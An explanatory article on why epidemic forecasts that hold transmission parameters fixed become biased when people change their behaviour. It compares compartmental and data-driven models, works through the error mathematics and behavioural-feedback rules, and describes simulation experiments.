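# Fixed parameters, changing behaviour and bias in epidemic forecasts

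## How compartmental and data-driven models forecast an epidemic

An epidemic forecast estimates how many people will catch a disease, go into hospital or die of it over the coming weeks or months. Health agencies use forecasts to decide where to send ventilators and antiviral drugs and when to bring in restrictions. Most forecasting models are either compartmental or data-driven. A compartmental model divides a population into disease states, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and sets the rates at which people move between them. It is the most common kind of mechanistic model, meaning one that represents how infection passes from person to person. A data-driven model is a statistical or machine-learning model that finds patterns in past data and extends them, without using transmission equations.

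During an epidemic, people see fewer friends, wear masks or work from home, and later drift back to old habits. Each change alters how fast the infection spreads, but many compartmental models keep the transmission rate constant. Critics argue that this biases forecasts, meaning their errors tend to go in one direction. They often add that data-driven models avoid the problem because they update. How far this holds depends on what stays fixed, how far ahead the forecast goes, and whether the model predicts a change in behaviour or only adjusts to it afterwards.

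### The SIR and SEIR equations

The simplest compartmental model, SIR, has three states. S is the number of people who are susceptible, I the number who are infectious, and R the number who have recovered with immunity or died. N is the whole population, S + I + R. Fujita and Akutsu (2025), in *Enhancing epidemic forecasting with a physics-informed spatial identity neural network*, write the equations for a single region like this:

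dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here dS/dt is the change in S per day, β (beta) is the transmission rate and γ (gamma) is the recovery rate. If people stay infectious for ten days on average, γ is 0.1 per day. The term βSI/N is the number of new infections per day. Each infectious person would infect β people a day if everyone were susceptible, but only a share S/N of the people they meet can still catch the disease.

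Behaviour affects β, which is the number of contacts per person per day multiplied by the chance of infection per contact. Someone with ten contacts a day and a 3% chance of infecting each has a β of 0.3. Working from home reduces contacts, while masks and open windows reduce the chance of infection per contact. Behaviour can also change γ, since a person who isolates when they fall ill stops infecting others sooner.

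Many infections have a latent period, in which a person carries the pathogen but cannot yet pass it on. The SEIR model gives these people a state of their own, E for exposed. Wang, Du and colleagues, in *SL-BiLEM* (2026), build on the standard version, in which people leave E at a rate σ (sigma), the inverse of the mean latent period. The equations for S and R stay as they were, and the middle of the model becomes:

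dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

Because of the extra state, a change in behaviour takes time to show in the data. If everyone stayed at home from tomorrow, people who caught the infection last week would still become infectious next week. Models used in practice add further states. The COVID-19 model in *Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has nine, and only three of them correspond to published data: reported cases, hospital admissions and reported deaths.

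Two summary numbers come out of these equations. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible and behaviour is normal. In both models above it equals β/γ, so the β of 0.3 and γ of 0.1 give an R0 of 3. The effective reproduction number, Rt, is the average number one case infects at time t, given immunity and behaviour at that time:

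Rt = (β(t)/γ) × S(t)/N

Written in terms of Rt, the SIR equation for infectious people simplifies to dI/dt = γI(Rt − 1). Infections grow while Rt is above 1 and shrink while it is below 1.

Rt can fall because fewer people remain susceptible or because β has dropped. An Rt of 3 falls to 1.5 if half the population becomes immune, or if nobody is immune and everyone halves their contacts. A few weeks of case counts can look much the same either way. The difference matters for a forecast because immunity usually lasts for months at least, while people can return to their previous level of contact in a week.

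### How a forecaster gets from equations to a forecast

*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* (Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to calibrate the model's parameters to the incidence data up to a given day and then run the model forward from that day.

Calibration means searching for the parameter values that bring the model's curve closest to the observed one. Forecasters usually fix some parameters and estimate the rest. Qian and colleagues take seven as known, including average latent and infectious periods of four days each and the assumption that half of all infections are reported. They estimate three: the transmission rate, the chance that an infection leads to hospital and the chance that a hospital stay ends in death. To run the model forward, the forecaster also needs the numbers of susceptible and infectious people on the forecast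 date. Nobody counts these directly, and different combinations of them can produce the same reported cases. In their 2022 survey, *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues note that a small error in the estimated parameters may lead to very different predictions.

### What "fixed" can mean

Complaints about "fixed" models run together four separate things, and a forecaster can update any one of them while leaving the others alone.

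State resetting corrects a model's current numbers of infected and susceptible people to match the latest data before forecasting. A model whose state is reset every week can still use a transmission rate, β, from three months ago.

Refitting a model means estimating its parameters again each time new data arrive. Qian and colleagues add each new week of data, refit, and then forecast the following one to four weeks. A fixed-parameter model, in the strict sense, has a transmission rate, β, that stays constant over the whole fitted period and the forecast. Refitting such a model updates β, but each fit still assumes that it is constant. A single β fitted to six months of data averages old behaviour with new, while one fitted to the last three weeks mostly reflects current behaviour.

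Learned models can also have fixed parameters. The network in *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) is trained once, on synthetic epidemics, and needs no retraining for new observations or flu seasons. The forecasters estimate the epidemic's parameters separately.

Refitting cannot correct a misspecified model, one whose equations cannot match the process that produced the data, whatever their parameters. One remedy is behavioural feedback, a rule that lowers transmission as illness or deaths rise and lets it recover as illness falls. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, do this by letting the share of people who comply with protective measures change with perceived risk and the costs of complying. Another remedy is a semi-mechanistic model, which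 keeps a simple transmission equation but estimates Rt from data as it changes. Letting β vary along a curve chosen in advance is a weaker fix. According to *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (2026), such a curve can itself introduce bias when nobody knows how transmission changed.

The last is the assumed path of transmission after the forecast date. Every forecast has one, stated or not, so it is easy to overlook. Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026), in *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, point out that fitting a model to past data gives β(t) only for the past, while running the model forward also requires future values. They predict those values with a separate machine-learning model fed with weather data.

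Even with good data on current behaviour, a model still has to assume how people will behave after the forecast date. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) includes a mobility-driven model, which is a compartmental model fed with data on people's movements. For each four-week forecast in the autumn of 2020, it used measured contact patterns up to the forecast date and then repeated the last one, since no later mobility data existed yet. The paper's main model instead tries to predict behaviour by having a language model generate new contact patterns as the projected epidemic unfolds.

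### Data-driven models

The plainest data-driven model is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own recent values. For weekly cases y it might read:

y(t+1) = a + b₁y(t) + b₂y(t−1) + error

The forecaster estimates a, b₁ and b₂ from past data. If they are 0, 1.5 and −0.5, next week's cases equal this week's plus half of the latest change. If cases went from 100 to 140, the forecast is 160, and feeding each forecast back into the equation gives 170 and then 175 for the following two weeks. The equation has no terms for susceptible people, contacts or immunity. Its coefficients describe a pattern in the past data, in which growth tends to fade by half each week.

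The widely used ARIMA models forecast day-to-day or week-to-week changes in infections from earlier changes. *Investigating Forecasting Models for Pandemic Infections Using Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Komodromos, Malialis and Kolios, 2025) uses an ARIMA variant and a method that combines many decision trees, with data from Cyprus on infections, vaccination, weather and the strictness of government policy. Neural networks can pick up more complicated patterns but need more data, which is a handicap early in an outbreak.

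An autoregression also has fixed parameters. Its b₁ and b₂ stay the same until someone refits them, while the latest value of y, which acts as the current state, changes each week. While nearly everyone is susceptible, an SIR model with constant β multiplies the number of infectious people by the same factor every day, e^(β−γ), or about 1.22 for the example above. An autoregression with one lag and a coefficient of 1.22 gives the same forecast. The forecasts diverge when susceptible people start to run out, because growth slows in the SIR model but not in the autoregression.

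### Horizons, scores and scenarios

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks. Rodríguez and colleagues call forecasts of up to four or five weeks short-term and report that accuracy drops quickly beyond the first weeks. The assumed path of transmission matters more at longer horizons. People already infected on the forecast date largely determine the outcome over one week, but over three months behaviour that nobody has yet observed can dominate it.

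Good forecasts come as ranges, and forecasters commonly grade them with the weighted interval score (WIS). It starts from a single prediction interval with lower end l and upper end u, which should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. The interval score is the width, u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α for every unit by which the outcome falls outside. Take an 80% interval (α = 0.2) of 100 to 200 cases. If 150 cases occur, the score is 100. If 230 occur, it is 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. A more cautious interval of 50 to 250 would have scored 200 both times. Lower is better, so the score rewards narrow ranges only as long as they hold the truth. WIS combines K such intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

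WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

ISₖ is the interval score for the k-th interval, and COVID-19 forecasters typically used eleven intervals. The total does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low, so checking for bias requires separating the penalties for overshooting and undershooting.

WIS is in the units of the forecast, so a score of 400 cases means little without another score to compare it with. The usual comparison is the last-value baseline, which forecasts that the next weeks will equal the latest observation. This amounts to assuming that Rt stays at 1, which is often nearly true around a peak or on a plateau. Comparisons are fairest in a forecast hub, which collects forecasts from many teams in one format before the outcome is known. Hubs usually also publish an ensemble, which combines forecasts from several models.

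Wang and colleagues distinguish forecasts, which estimate "what will happen", from scenarios, which estimate "what would happen if" certain conditions held. A modeller might simulate an epidemic with 20%, 50% and 80% of people wearing masks, without claiming that any of the three is likely. A scenario that assumes unchanged contacts is not wrong merely because people later change their contacts, but it is misleading if someone presents or reads it as a forecast.

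### The case against fixed parameters, and the case against learning from the past

The strongest argument against fixed parameters is that they restrict the shape of the epidemic curve. If β is constant, infections in an SIR model peak only when enough people have caught the disease to reduce the susceptible share of the population to 1/R0. At an R0 of 3, that means two-thirds of the population must be infected. If people become frightened and change their behaviour, and the epidemic peaks when 5% have been infected, no constant β fits both the steep rise and the early peak. Refitting only produces another curve of the wrong shape. A data-driven model doesn't assume this shape, so when the observed curve flattens, the forecast flattens at the next update.

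Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* that transmission varies with season, behaviour, policy and immunity, so assuming constant parameters "can induce systematic bias and degrade peak predictions". Fujita and Akutsu add that parameters fitted to past data or set by hand do not reflect any change during the forecast period, and that the resulting errors can accumulate from step to step.

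The opposing claim is that changing behaviour undermines data-driven models. Wang and colleagues argue that when a government announces a lockdown, the statistical relationships in the earlier data stop holding, and they expect data-driven models to "fail catastrophically". Before a lockdown, two weeks of rising cases meant a third week of rising cases, but afterwards cases may fall instead. With a compartmental model, the forecaster can at least lower β on the day of the announcement, before case counts change.

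This problem predates COVID-19. Rodríguez and colleagues recount the history of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from the volume of 45 search queries chosen from some 50 million candidates. Its estimates later became inaccurate at times, and Google dropped it. One likely reason for the inaccuracy is that people changed how they searched, so the same search volume no longer corresponded to the same amount of flu.

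Some critics of fixed parameters accept much of this. Su and colleagues write that deep-learning models may give physically inconsistent forecasts at long horizons or when conditions shift, and Qian and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning in general. Both groups respond by combining the two kinds of model, which only makes sense if neither is reliable alone. An updating model corrects itself once a change has reached the data, so the dispute is about how long that takes and how large the error grows in the meantime.

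### How common the fixed assumption is

According to *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, most models assume constant contact patterns. TechTarget reported that a research team examined nine prominent COVID-19 models and blamed their failures mainly on key parameters that stayed fixed over time.

In *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*, Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues (2026) collected every peer-reviewed model they could find that used Belgian data. Of the 105 models, 48 (46%) had a behavioural component, whether voluntary or driven by policy.

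| Type of model | With a behavioural component |
|---|---|
| Compartmental | 25 of 35 |
| Agent-based (simulates individuals) | 8 of 8 |
| Regression | 7 of 18 |
| Curve-fitting without transmission (phenomenological) | 2 of 12 |
| Time-series | 0 of 4 |
| Machine-learning | 0 of 4 |

Compartmental models were far more likely to represent behaviour than data-driven ones, although they are usually the ones criticised for ignoring changes in it. Behaviour appeared in 33 of the 39 models that assessed measures such as lockdowns and in 15 of the 23 that forecast more than a month ahead, but short-term forecasts often left it out. Bagaforo and colleagues think leaving it out may be adequate while conditions are stable.

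The models outside the 46% did not necessarily hold β constant. Many models in the review were built to estimate Rt as it changed, which allows for behaviour without representing it explicitly, and time-series models have no β. The review also covers only one country's published work. In the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the review used for comparison and which was dedicated to forecasting, only 15 of 67 models explicitly included behaviour.

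Of the 48 models that included changing behaviour, 32 drew on mobility data or surveys of social contacts, and most of the other 16 changed transmission on the dates when governments introduced their policies. None of the 48 had a feedback rule through which the epidemic itself changed people's behaviour. Surveys, phone records and policy dates describe behaviour only up to the present, so a forecaster using any of these models still had to specify future behaviour by hand.

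## What the mathematics says about forecast error when contacts change

The SIR equations show how much forecast error a wrong assumption about future contacts causes. The calculation is simplest early in an epidemic, when few people are immune.

### The size of the error

While S/N is close to 1, the equation for infectious people reduces to dI/dt = (β(t) − γ)I. Over a horizon of h days, the number of infectious people grows by a factor of

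exp[ ∫₀ʰ (β(t) − γ) dt ]

A fixed-parameter forecast uses the same expression with a single fitted value, β̂, in place of β(t). Dividing the forecast by the outcome cancels the starting number of cases and the recovery rate:

forecast / outcome = exp[ ∫₀ʰ (β̂ − β(t)) dt ]

The error depends only on the gap between the assumed and true transmission rates, added up over the forecast horizon. That sum is an exponent, so the error from even a small gap compounds.

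Suppose β is 0.25 and γ is 0.1 per day. A fixed-parameter forecast predicts that infections will grow exp(0.15 × 14) = 8.2-fold in 14 days. If people halve their contacts on the day of the forecast, β drops to 0.125 and infections grow exp(0.025 × 14) = 1.4-fold, so the forecast is 5.8 times too high. The same drop in contacts makes a 7-day forecast 2.4 times too high and a 28-day forecast 33 times too high.

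In the reverse case, a forecaster fits the model while people are being careful, estimates β at 0.125 and expects infections to grow 1.4-fold. People then drop their precautions, β returns to 0.25 and infections grow 8.2-fold, about six times the forecast. A model with a fixed β therefore overpredicts infections when people become more careful and underpredicts them when they relax. The overprediction looks worse as a percentage error (475% too high against 83% too low), but both forecasts are wrong by the same factor.

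The formula is exact only when the model has no latent period and almost everyone is susceptible. With a four-day latent period and the same β and γ, infections grow more slowly and respond later to the change in contacts. The forecast is then 3.3-fold growth over 14 days, which is 2.2 times the outcome of 1.5-fold. In a large epidemic, the overshoot is also limited because the forecast epidemic runs out of susceptible people.

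### What refitting can and cannot correct

Contacts seldom halve overnight. More often β drifts, so suppose it falls by d per day and the forecaster estimates it from the last w days. The estimate is roughly the average over that window, which is the value of β from w/2 days ago. On the forecast date it is already too high by dw/2, and s days later it is too high by d(w/2 + s). Adding this gap up over h days gives

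forecast / outcome = exp[ d(wh/2 + h²/2) ]

With d = 0.002 and a 14-day window, the forecast is about 1.5 times too high at 14 days and 3.2 times too high at 28. The drift is modest, since a β of 0.25 would fall only to 0.194 after four weeks.

| Data used to estimate β | Overshoot at 14 days | Overshoot at 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Last 56 days | 2.7 times | 10.5 times |
| Last 14 days | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
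| Last 7 days | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Today's β known exactly | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |

Refitting on recent data removes most of the error caused by old data, which is the wh/2 part of the exponent. It does not reduce the h²/2 part, which comes from changes after the forecast date. Very short windows also make the estimate of β noisy, because they contain few data points. An error of 0.02 in β makes a 28-day forecast too high or too low by a factor of 1.75.

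After a sudden change in contacts, refitting corrects the forecast only gradually. One week after contacts halve, half the data in a 14-day fitting window come from before the change. The fitted β is therefore about 0.19 instead of 0.125, and a new 14-day forecast is 2.4 times the correct value. A week later, all the data in the window come from after the change, and the forecast is right if contacts don't change again. Reporting delays make this correction take longer.

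A data-driven model that extends the average growth rate of cases over the last w days makes exactly the same error as a compartmental model, since the growth rate is β − γ and γ cancels. The error comes from the assumed future path of transmission, and both kinds of model assume one.

Some forecasting models assume that growth fades. For example, an autoregression on the logarithm of cases might assume that the growth rate halves each week. If infections have been growing at 0.15 a day, it forecasts 2.2-fold growth over the next two weeks. This is 1.5 times too high if people halve their contacts, which is much closer than the fixed-β forecast, but 3.7 times too low if they carry on as before. The model does not account for behaviour, so its forecast is the same in both cases and just happens to be closer to the outcome when people halve their contacts.

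Extending the trend in β has the same weakness. A forecaster who knows today's β and assumes it will keep falling by 0.002 a day makes no error while the decline lasts, but if the decline stops on the forecast date, the 28-day forecast is less than half the actual value.

### Rules that tie transmission to the epidemic

Behavioural feedback replaces the guess about future transmission with a rule. Usually the rule multiplies β₀, the transmission rate under normal behaviour, by a factor between 0 and 1. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) compare three such rules in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*. Writing m for deaths per day and ζ (zeta) for the public's sensitivity to them, the rules are:

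- exponential: β = β₀e^(−ζm)
- rational: β = β₀/(1 + ζm)
- mixed: β = β₀e^(−ζm)/(1 + ζm)

With ζ at 0.05, the top of the range they allow, the share of normal transmission that remains is:

| Deaths per day | Exponential | Rational | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 67% | 40% |
| 50 | 8% | 29% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 17% | 0.1% |

The exponential and rational rules give similar transmission at 10 deaths a day, but at 100 the rational rule gives about 25 times as much as the exponential one. So a forecaster who fits either rule to a mild first wave is extrapolating if the next wave is worse.

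People may respond to past deaths as well as current ones. In *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020) divide β by 1 + (δ/δc)ᵏ + (D/Dc)ᵏ, where δ is the current death rate, D is total deaths, and δc and Dc are the levels at which each alone would halve β. The exponent k sets how abruptly people react. After a peak, caution based on current deaths fades as those deaths fall, but caution based on total deaths persists because the total never falls.

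In other rules, behaviour changes at its own speed. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, modify the rational form so that people react to the death rate they perceive, which lags the actual rate. The lag can differ between rising and falling deaths, because people and governments may take precautions faster than they abandon them. Hong and colleagues set β = β₀(1 − x), where x is the share of people who comply with distancing, and x grows whenever complying benefits people more than ignoring the advice.

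Choosing among these rules is difficult. Hong and colleagues note that behavioural parameters are hard to estimate from epidemic data, especially early on, and that different formulations can fit the same data about equally well but imply different dynamics.

### One peak, a plateau or several waves

If people respond instantly to current infections, feedback flattens the epidemic but still leaves a single peak. Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Network Behavioral-Feedback SIR Epidemic Model*, credit this result to Capasso and Serio, who published the first feedback model in 1978. The reason is short. Take the rule β = β₀/(1 + ay), where y is the share of people who are infectious and a is their sensitivity to it. Then, writing s for the share still susceptible,

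Rt = R0 × s/(1 + ay)

At a peak or a trough, Rt is exactly 1 and y is momentarily steady, so behaviour is steady too. Susceptible people are still becoming infected, so Rt must be falling. Rt can therefore pass through 1 only while falling, and y cannot rise a second time. Alutto, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral-feedback SIR epidemic model*, extend the argument to people who also take more risks when a large share of the population is still susceptible, and derive the height of the peak.

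With feedback, the epidemic peaks much earlier than in a fixed-parameter model. At the peak, Rt = 1, so s = (1 + ay)/R0, compared with 1/R0 without feedback. The epidemic can therefore peak while most people are still susceptible, which no constant β can fit.

After the turn, infections may hardly decline at all. As cases fall people relax, and relaxing keeps cases from falling further. In Weitz and colleagues' model the death rate settles near the level at which caution just offsets transmission:

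δ ≈ δc(R0 − 1)^(1/k)

With an R0 of 3, k = 2 and a δc of 50 deaths a day in a population of 10 million, the plateau is about 71 deaths a day. If 1% of infections are fatal, this means about 7,100 new infections a day, or 0.07% of the population. At that rate, it takes months for the number of susceptible people to fall enough to end the plateau.

Repeated waves need a delay or some other form of memory. Weitz and colleagues add a hospital stay before death, so that people react to infections from weeks earlier. They respond late when infections rise and stay cautious after infections have fallen. Lengthening the average stay from 7 to 28 days makes deaths swing further above and below the plateau. *Behavior-induced oscillations in epidemic outbreaks with distributed memory* (2025) describes a common finding in this literature, that delayed feedback alone can sustain waves without seasons,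 births or waning immunity. Its model holds the number of susceptible people constant, which is a reasonable approximation only while few people have been infected.

Gradual changes in behaviour can have the same effect as a delay. In Hong and colleagues' model, the epidemic has one sharp peak unless a person surrounded by people who ignore the rules still gains by complying when infections are high. In that case, infections oscillate with lower peaks, and the oscillations shrink over time or, for some payoffs, grow at first.

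The simplest feedback rules conflict with some data. Weitz and colleagues compared deaths with Google mobility data in 17 US states and found that mobility began to rise before deaths peaked in most of them, but not in New York or Washington. If people responded only to current deaths, they would become more cautious until the peak. A model reproduced the early rise in mobility when it included fatigue, meaning that people return to normal movement as total deaths mount, provided that each contact also became less risky, for instance through masks.

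A plateau in infections doesn't prove that people are changing their behaviour in response to the epidemic. According to *Plateaus, rebounds and the effects of individual behaviours in epidemics*, plateaus can also arise when people differ in how much risk they take and their habits shift at random. The infection quickly reaches the people who take the most risks, and others who drift into risky behaviour then replace them. Depending on how fast habits shift, the same model produces a plateau, a rebound or a single peak.

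### Why feedback cannot increase the total

Let A be the share of the population that catches the infection by the end of the epidemic. Dividing the SIR equation for susceptible people by S and integrating over the whole epidemic gives

−ln(1 − A) = (1/N) ∫ β(t)I(t) dt

If feedback only lowers transmission, β(t) never exceeds β₀, and replacing β(t) with β₀ can only increase the right-hand side. The remaining integral, ∫I dt, is the total time that people spend infectious. It equals AN/γ, because AN people are each infectious for an average of 1/γ days. Since β₀/γ is R0,

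−ln(1 − A)/A ≤ R0

The left-hand side equals 1 + A/2 + A²/3 + …, which rises with A. In a model with constant β₀ the two sides are equal, which gives the classical final-size relation of Kermack and McKendrick from 1927. Any larger A would make the left-hand side exceed R0, so feedback cannot raise the total above the fixed-parameter result for the same R0. At an R0 of 3, the maximum is 94% of the population.

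Pant and colleagues prove the general theorem for a model that also has a latent period and deaths. The theorem covers any feedback rule that keeps transmission between zero and its normal level, and extends earlier results for particular SIR models. The proof assumes a closed population that is almost entirely susceptible at the start, with no reinfection. The proof would fail if people compensated after a wave by seeing more friends than usual, because β would then exceed β₀.

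Pant and colleagues describe two biases, an R0 that is too low and a forecast total that is too high, as "an inevitable mathematical consequence" of ignoring feedback. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it compares models with the same R0. A fixed-parameter model fitted to an epidemic with feedback usually gets a lower R0, because its single β averages normal and cautious behaviour. That lower R0 reduces the forecast total. In Pant and colleagues' fits to COVID-19 deaths, the fixed-parameter models still gave higher totals than the feedback models did, but this is an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theorem.

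Some kinds of feedback also set a minimum on how many people are eventually infected. If caution disappears once infections do, transmission returns to normal, and a few new cases can restart the epidemic unless the susceptible share is already below 1/R0. Alutto and colleagues' network paper proves the general result that disease-free states with too many susceptible people are unstable. At an R0 of 3, at least two-thirds of people must eventually catch the infection unless something else, such as a vaccine, intervenes. This minimum does not apply if caution is long-lasting.

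When ill and healthy people change their behaviour by different amounts, Brauer (2011), in *A simple model for behaviour change in epidemics*, derives only upper and lower bounds. In one of his simulations, healthy people keep 90% of their contacts and infectious people 80%. An epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.8 under normal behaviour then reaches about 52% of the population instead of 73%. A calculation that allowed only for the change in the reproduction number would give 54%.

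### Why early speed stops predicting the total

In the simple SIR model, the early growth rate is β − γ, so if the recovery rate γ is known, early growth gives R0, and the final-size relation then gives the total number of infections. Eksin, Paarporn and Weitz show in *Systematic biases in disease forecasting*, posted in 2018, that early growth no longer determines the total when people reduce their contacts in response to current or cumulative cases. The epidemic starts at nearly the same speed with or without this response, but the final number of cases is much smaller with it.

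A worked example shows how far the outcomes can diverge. Take three SIR epidemics with an R0 of 3. In one of them β is constant. In another β is β₀/(1 + 50y), so transmission halves when 2% of people are infectious. In the last, y is replaced by the share who have ever caught the infection. Solving the equations gives:

| People respond to | Infectious at the peak | Ever infected by the peak | Ever infected in total |
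|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 67% | 94% |
| Current infections | 3% | 14% | 69% |
| Cumulative infections | 1.3% | 4% | 7% |

While fewer than one person in 10,000 is infectious, the responses lower β by less than 1%, and no realistic case count could distinguish the three curves. A forecaster with perfect data from those weeks would know R0 precisely but not how people will respond to a level of illness they have not yet seen, and so could not tell whether 7% or 94% of the population would catch the infection. For the same reason, Eksin and colleagues argue for putting behaviour into the model itself, since repeated updating did little to correct a simple SIR model in their simulations.

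### Why Rt stays near 1, and why a naive forecast does well

Feedback pulls Rt towards 1. When Rt is well above 1, cases rise until people become cautious, which lowers Rt. When it is well below 1, cases fall, people relax and Rt rises again. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore call a reproduction number of 1 a "natural attractor". In the middle row of the table above, Rt falls below 1 at the peak and then stays at about 0.94 for most of the long decline. In general, it settles at about 1 − R0/a, so the more sensitive people are, the closer it stays to 1.

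Several models with quite different assumptions about people bring Rt close to 1. *Behavioural response to heterogeneous severity of COVID-19 explains temporal variation of cases* reports that Rt oscillates around 1 in its own model and a series of earlier ones, in which protection depends on the overall risk of infection. In *Individual risk-aversion responses tune epidemics to critical transmissibility (R = 1)*, Manrubia and Zanette (2021) simulated 10 million individuals who each become more careful as infections rise and bolder after an exposure that does not infect them. The faster they regained their confidence, the more waves occurred and the closer the average Rt came to 1. When individuals ignored the risk, there was one wave and the average Rt did not converge to 1.

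Real data fit this pattern but don't show that feedback causes it. Costello, Watts and Howe (2022), in *Homeostatic behavioural response to COVID-19 infections returns R to a set-point*, found a median estimated R of 1.0 across 187 countries. Countries with stricter and looser government measures had nearly the same median, 1.02 and 1.0 respectively. But any disease that circulates for two years without vanishing or infecting everyone must have periods of growth and decline that roughly cancel out. Seasonal waves would also produce a median near 1.

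The last-value baseline, which assumes no change, does well when Rt is near 1. With an Rt of 0.94 and an infectious period of ten days, infections fall by about 4% a week, so the baseline is only 18% too high after four weeks. To do better, a model that estimates Rt has to estimate it to within about 0.06, which is difficult with noisy case counts. Rahmandad and colleagues use this to explain why the baseline beat many of the models submitted to the US COVID-19 forecast hub.

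The baseline can be more accurate than the fixed-parameter forecast even during rapid growth, when the baseline's assumption is plainly wrong. In the opening example, where contacts halved, the baseline would have been 1.4 times too low after 14 days, while the fixed-parameter forecast was 5.8 times too high. If people had not changed their behaviour, the baseline would have been 8.2 times too low and the fixed-parameter forecast would have been right.

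A last-value forecast also does badly when people's tolerance for risk changes. Costello and colleagues argue that government restrictions lower the level at which cases settle, and that R then returns to 1. As cases move from one plateau to another, a last-value forecast is too high after restrictions begin and too low after they end.

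## Experiments on simulated epidemics

When a forecast of a real epidemic fails, the cause could be faulty case counts, a badly estimated parameter or the wrong kind of model, and nobody knows the true transmission rate. In a simulated epidemic, researchers set the rules, so they know Rt and the number of susceptible people on every day. They can give two models the same data and trace the difference in error to the models' form. They can also run hundreds of epidemics. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* (Green, Overton and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations partly because single epidemics provide too little data to tell forecasting methods apart.

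### Correcting a model with a Kalman filter

Eksin and colleagues used simulation to test whether a steady supply of data can rescue a model that leaves out behaviour. They corrected their models with a Kalman filter, a method that weighs a model's prediction against each new observation according to how uncertain each one is. Epidemic forecasters often use a version that runs many copies of one model at once. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics* describes the procedure for flu in Hong Kong:

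1. Create 500 copies of the model, each with its own random but plausible values for the number of susceptible people, the number of infectious people and R0.
2. Run every copy forward by one week. The average of the copies is the prediction, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.
3. Compare the prediction with that week's data and adjust the copies towards the data.
4. Repeat every week up to the forecast date, then run the copies forward for 26 weeks without further correction.

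In step 3, as *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong* explains, the corrected average is a weighted average of the prediction and the observation. The weight on the observation is

K = (variance of prediction) / (variance of prediction + variance of observation)

Suppose the copies predict 200 cases with a standard deviation of 40, and the data show 140 cases with a standard deviation of 20. Then K = 1600/(1600 + 400) = 0.8, and the corrected figure is 200 − 0.8 × 60 = 152 cases.

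According to *Predictability in process-based ensemble forecast of influenza*, the filter also corrects unobserved quantities, using how they vary with the observed quantity across the copies. If copies with a β 0.004 higher tend to predict 10 more cases, then lowering the case estimate by 48 also lowers β by about 0.019, for example from 0.25 to 0.231. A filter can therefore reset the state and refit the parameters in one step.

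Eksin and colleagues simulated outbreaks in which people reduced their contacts as cases rose. They forecast these outbreaks repeatedly with two SIR models, one plain and one that included the behavioural response, and updated both with a Kalman filter. The plain model's forecasts stayed poor despite repeated observations, while the behavioural model recovered from its early errors. Eksin told Medical Xpress (2019) that the goal was to forecast an outbreak's course even when the model started from inaccurate information.

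A plain SIR model can fail even with perfect data, as one of the epidemics from the previous section shows. R0 is 3 and people respond to current infections, so the epidemic peaks when 14% of the population have caught the infection and 3% are infectious. Suppose a filter estimates both figures exactly on that day but leaves β at its original value. The model then forecasts that the infectious share will rise to 24%, when it is about to fall.

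If the filter also lowers β until the model matches the current Rt of 1, the forecast is nearly right for the next four weeks. But the model keeps β at this lower value, so it forecasts that the epidemic will end after about 35% of people have been infected. People relax as cases fall, so the true figure is 69%, and refitting has turned a large overprediction at long range into a large underprediction.

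Eksin and colleagues' experiment favoured models with feedback, because the model that did well included the kind of behavioural response that the researchers had built into the simulated outbreak. In a real epidemic, forecasters have to guess how people will change their behaviour.

### When transmission changes abruptly

A plain SIR model is also a weak baseline, since a forecaster can let β change over time without modelling behaviour. Temfack and Wyse (2025), in *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling*, compared two models that let transmission vary in this way, an SEIR model and a Hawkes process. The Hawkes process is a semi-mechanistic model in which today's expected cases equal Rt times a weighted sum of earlier cases, with a reduction for people who have already had the infection. In both models, transmission follows a random walk, so each day's value is the previous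 day's plus or minus a random step. Both update their estimates daily.

In one test, Temfack and Wyse simulated an epidemic among 50,000 people. They held β at 0.35 until day 40, cut it to 0.1 on day 41 and raised it gradually from day 80 until it reached 0.29 on day 93. With an average infectious period of six days, Rt fell from about 2 to 0.6 and later rose well above 1. The models received data up to day 79 and forecast the next 21 days, which covered the whole resurgence. The table shows the models' typical errors (root mean square error).

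| Quantity | SEIR | Hawkes process |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cases, days 1–79 (fit) | 11.5 | 7.1 |
| Daily cases, days 80–100 (forecast) | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Rt, days 80–100 (forecast) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The Hawkes process followed the sudden drop on day 41 more closely, but neither model predicted the resurgence. A random walk is as likely to go up as down, so its central forecast keeps transmission at its current level. However, the random walk widened both models' 95% ranges enough to contain every daily case count in the forecast period.

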